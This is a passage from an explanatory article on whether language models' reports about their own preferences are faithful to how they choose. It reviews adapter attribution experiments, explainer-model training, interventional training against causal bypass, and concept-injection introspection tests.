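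The results of *Introspection Adapters* (2026) fit this account. The paper trains a different kind of adapter, which makes models report behaviours they have learned. On Qwen3-14B, single-layer adapters worked better as the researchers moved them from the early to the middle layers, then worse beyond the middle. This likewise suggests that the adapter has to act before certain later components.

Atkinson and colleagues repeated part of their work on Gemma-4, using one small model and one with 31 billion parameters. Of 15 training configurations, only runs of the larger model combined decision performance of at least 0.9 with faithfulness of at least 0.8. All the other runs that chose well had faithfulness of 0.3 or less. Gemma didn't show Qwen's late jump in faithfulness. Within a run, faithfulness either rose along with decision performance or stayed low. But when the researchers removed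 layers from a faithful Gemma adapter, they again found that the preference acted early, which supports the role of location.

### Comparing the two computations

If one internal cause produces both the choice and the report, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both. To test this, the researchers needed many faithful and unfaithful models that made similar choices. They trained pairs of much smaller adapters, each pair for a single new character, with one adapter on top of checkpoint 1000 and the other on top of checkpoint 3000. The checkpoints stayed fixed, and both adapters in a pair saw the same data and started from the same values. The researchers kept 32 pairs. In each, both adapters had decision performance of at least 0.9 and gave usable reports at least 90 percent of the time, and faithfulness was below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one.

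They then gave each part of the small adapter an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributed to the task. The method is a form of integrated gradients, which earlier served to estimate a price weight. Here it turns the whole adapter up from zero to full strength instead of moving between two prices. At strength β, the loss is

L(β) = KL(output with the full adapter ‖ output with the adapter at strength β)

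where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. For choices, the researchers calculate it at the token that gives the letter. For reports, they average it over the tokens that give the numbers. The score for one output dimension of one adapter matrix pair is

a = Σₜ (1/K) Σₖ δₜ(βₖ) × gₜ(βₖ)

Here δₜ is what the adapter would add at token t at full strength, gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scaled addition, and the K strengths are spaced evenly between 0 and 1. For K = 7, they are 1/14, 3/14 and so on up to 13/14. Turning on the adapter reduces the loss, so the most important parts have the most negative scores. The researchers average over 50 prompts for each task.

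This gives one long list of scores for choosing and another for reporting. Their cosine similarity is

similarity = (a_choice · a_report) / (|a_choice| × |a_report|)

Suppose three parts have invented scores of (−4, −1, 0) for choosing. If their scores for reporting are (−3, −2, 0), the similarity is about 0.94, because both tasks depend mainly on the first part. If their scores for reporting are (0, −1, −4), the similarity is only about 0.06.

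The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36. Choosing ten pairs at random instead of using the selection rules still gave a difference of 0.21, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.33.

The adapter's importance scores for reporting peaked at layer 38 in both the faithful and the unfaithful models. Its scores for choosing also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. In the unfaithful models, then, the preference affected the choice mainly at later layers than it affected the report.

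Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching parts of the adapter on and off. They ranked its matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top k and measured the effect on the other task:

share recovered = 1 − KL(full ‖ top k) / KL(full ‖ none)

For example, if the divergence was 0.50 without the small adapter and 0.10 with the selected matrices, those matrices would have recovered 80 percent of the adapter's effect. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in the faithful adapters. This is consistent with more of the adapter serving both tasks, but it also means that using the scores to select matrices doesn't explain all of the faithful adapters' advantage.

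### What the similarity leaves out

This method finds where preference information acts, not the value of each attribute weight. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the cosine unchanged. The loss also doesn't distinguish liking from disliking, because KL measures only how much the output changes. An adapter that makes Gregor Samsa avoid noisy washing machines and one that makes him seek them out could have the same scores. The scores aren't split by price, noise and size either, so the method couldn't supply the −3, +4 and +1 in the headphones example.

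Atkinson and colleagues describe high similarity as sufficient evidence of faithfulness. Their adapters fit this pattern, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. A model could use the same matrices for both tasks and still swap the weights on price and rating when it writes the report.

The comparison between groups is also confounded, because every faithful adapter has the late base and every unfaithful one has the early base. The similarity might therefore reflect something else that changed between the two checkpoints, and 32 pairs built on the same two bases don't rule this out. A test within one model would be more convincing. The researchers ran one at checkpoint 1000, where faithfulness varied a lot among the 100 characters, and found a correlation of only 0.197 between similarity and faithfulness (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). Similarity would then account for about 4 percent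 of the variation in faithfulness.

Noise may have weakened that result. Each character's faithfulness is a correlation over just five attributes, and the revealed weights come from 16 choices. Using probabilities instead of letters helps, but each character's score is still rough. The true relationship could be stronger than 0.197 or close to zero.

The groups also overlap too much to judge a single model by its similarity score. Similarity had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the faithful models, so a faithful model one standard deviation below its group's average would score 0.08, the same as the average for unfaithful models. Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility that such a model is a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports through a separate process. That would be causal bypassing, but the low score could equally be due to measurement error, and their data don't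 distinguish between the two.

The size of the difference depends on the number of steps in the integration:

| Steps | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

The estimate triples between three steps and four, then declines slowly. Its sign is stable, and the result clearly excludes zero at four or more steps. A run with 20 or 50 steps would show whether the decline stops.

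The models with these adapters are also very different from a shopping model. Their instilled preferences were linear by design and had only five attributes. A commercial model's preference for cheap headphones comes from its whole training, so there is no adapter whose strength can be raised from zero. Researchers would need another way to separate the preference from the rest of the model before comparing its role in the choice and the report. The reports here also wouldn't pass Song and colleagues' computation test, because averaging 24 reports takes more runs than fitting weights to 16 choices.

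### Training a model to explain itself

Researchers can train models to give accurate reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used standard interpretability methods to find facts about a target model, then trained an explainer model to predict them. The explainer had to describe what text activates an internal feature, predict the result of patching an activation, or predict whether deleting a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the target's answer.

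One hypothesis is that a model learns to explain itself better than other models learn to explain it. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain the original Qwen3-8B, predicted patching results exactly in 64.0 percent of cases, compared with 54.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training. For deleted hints, Qwen scored 83.4 percent and Llama 58.1 percent. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0 percent on patching and 8.9 percent on deleted hints, so it initially lacked this ability, or at least a prompt could not bring it out.

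The feature descriptions suggest where the advantage comes from. These are scores out of 100 for explaining Llama-3.1-8B:

| Explainer | Descriptions of new features | Descriptions of whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

A closely related model, Llama-3-8B, did as well as the target itself. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's. This gives the target an advantage over most other models, but a closely related model can share it. Strictly speaking, the explainer isn't describing itself, because training changes its parameters while the target stays fixed.

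The deleted-hint task resembles asking a shopping model, "Would you still recommend headphone A if the listing left out its price?" A trained model might answer accurately by working out what it would choose with and without the price. That prediction would be useful to a shopper, but whatever caused the original choice need not have produced it.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for that kind of gap. The researchers trained small Llama and Gemma models to report simple internal quantities, such as how strongly one MLP neuron responds to a given token. After ordinary training, the reports correlated well with the neuron's natural values. The researchers then replaced the value while the model ran. A report based on the neuron's actual value should follow the new value. For neurons in late layers, at tokens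 before the end of the text, the reports were no better than chance, so the models had learned to predict the value from something else that usually accompanies it. Reports on some early-layer neurons near the question were much more accurate, with correlations up to 0.86.

Plunkett and colleagues trained their models by rewarding accurate reports, however the models produced them, so the improvement in accuracy alone can't show that the reports became more grounded in the process that produced the choices.

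As a remedy, Tang and colleagues replaced the neuron's value at random during training and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement, alongside the usual training on natural values. The reports then followed replaced values much better and remained accurate on natural ones. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar text, and the gain was larger where ordinary training did worst, such as on Bengali, as Morris and Plunkett's argument would predict. However, the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers outside the training set. For neurons, the best results came from replacements drawn from a range ten times as wide as the natural one, so the model may partly have learned to detect extreme values. Applying this method to attribute weights would require finding a weight inside the model and a way to set it.

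### Detecting injected activations

In another kind of experiment, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to their activations and asked whether they detected anything. A report counted only if it came before the model mentioned the concept, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

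Morris and Plunkett considered this the only experiment so far that ruled out causal bypassing. A vector for "bread" could easily make a model talk about bread, but it has no obvious connection with the idea of having received an injection. A reader of their post objected that if the vector makes the model more likely to mention bread later, it could also make the model say "yes", because that answer lets it bring up the subject. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could still talk about any concept, which removed the need to say "yes". The model detected the injection in 18 percent of 50 trials, so the objection probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though the sample is too small to rule out some effect.

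Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran a similar test on open models and added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injected trials from normal ones, but they often reported the odd prompts as injections too. They still couldn't tell the two apart when given a separate answer option for manipulated prompts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual without monitoring their activations. They couldn't run the test on Claude because outsiders can't change its activations, so the Claude models Lindsey tested might do better.

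They also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large would depend causally on the internal state and would often be right, but few people would call it introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) interprets its own results more favourably, arguing that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates how to express it before answering.

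The information needed to pass such tests can be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the open model OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. Early in training, the model answered at chance, 11.1 percent, while a linear probe on its activations reached 98.3 percent. By the end of pretraining, the model reached 89.6 percent. The probe scored 37.2 percent even on an untrained network with random parameters. Success can therefore depend on a trace that the architecture passes along automatically. Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the trained model's accuracy to 37.7 percent.

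An attribute weight may be much harder to report than an injected concept. If the weight on price exists only as the sensitivity of the choice margin to price, a single comparison contains no separate activation for the model to report. A more relevant test would change the weight itself. Suppose a researcher doubles the internal effect of price, so that the price weight inferred from the model's choices goes from −3 to −6, while rating stays at +4 and the third attribute at +1. Ignoring signs, price's share of the total weight would rise from 37.5 to about 55 percent and overtake rating's. A grounded report should show the same shift, even though the prompt is unchanged.

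Even then, the intervention might only make the model more likely to talk about price, much as a "bread" vector makes it talk about bread. The researcher would also need a second intervention that makes the model talk more about price without changing its choices. If the stated weight rose just as much under the second intervention, it wouldn't be tracking the weight behind the choice. No published study appears to have run this pair of tests on product attributes.
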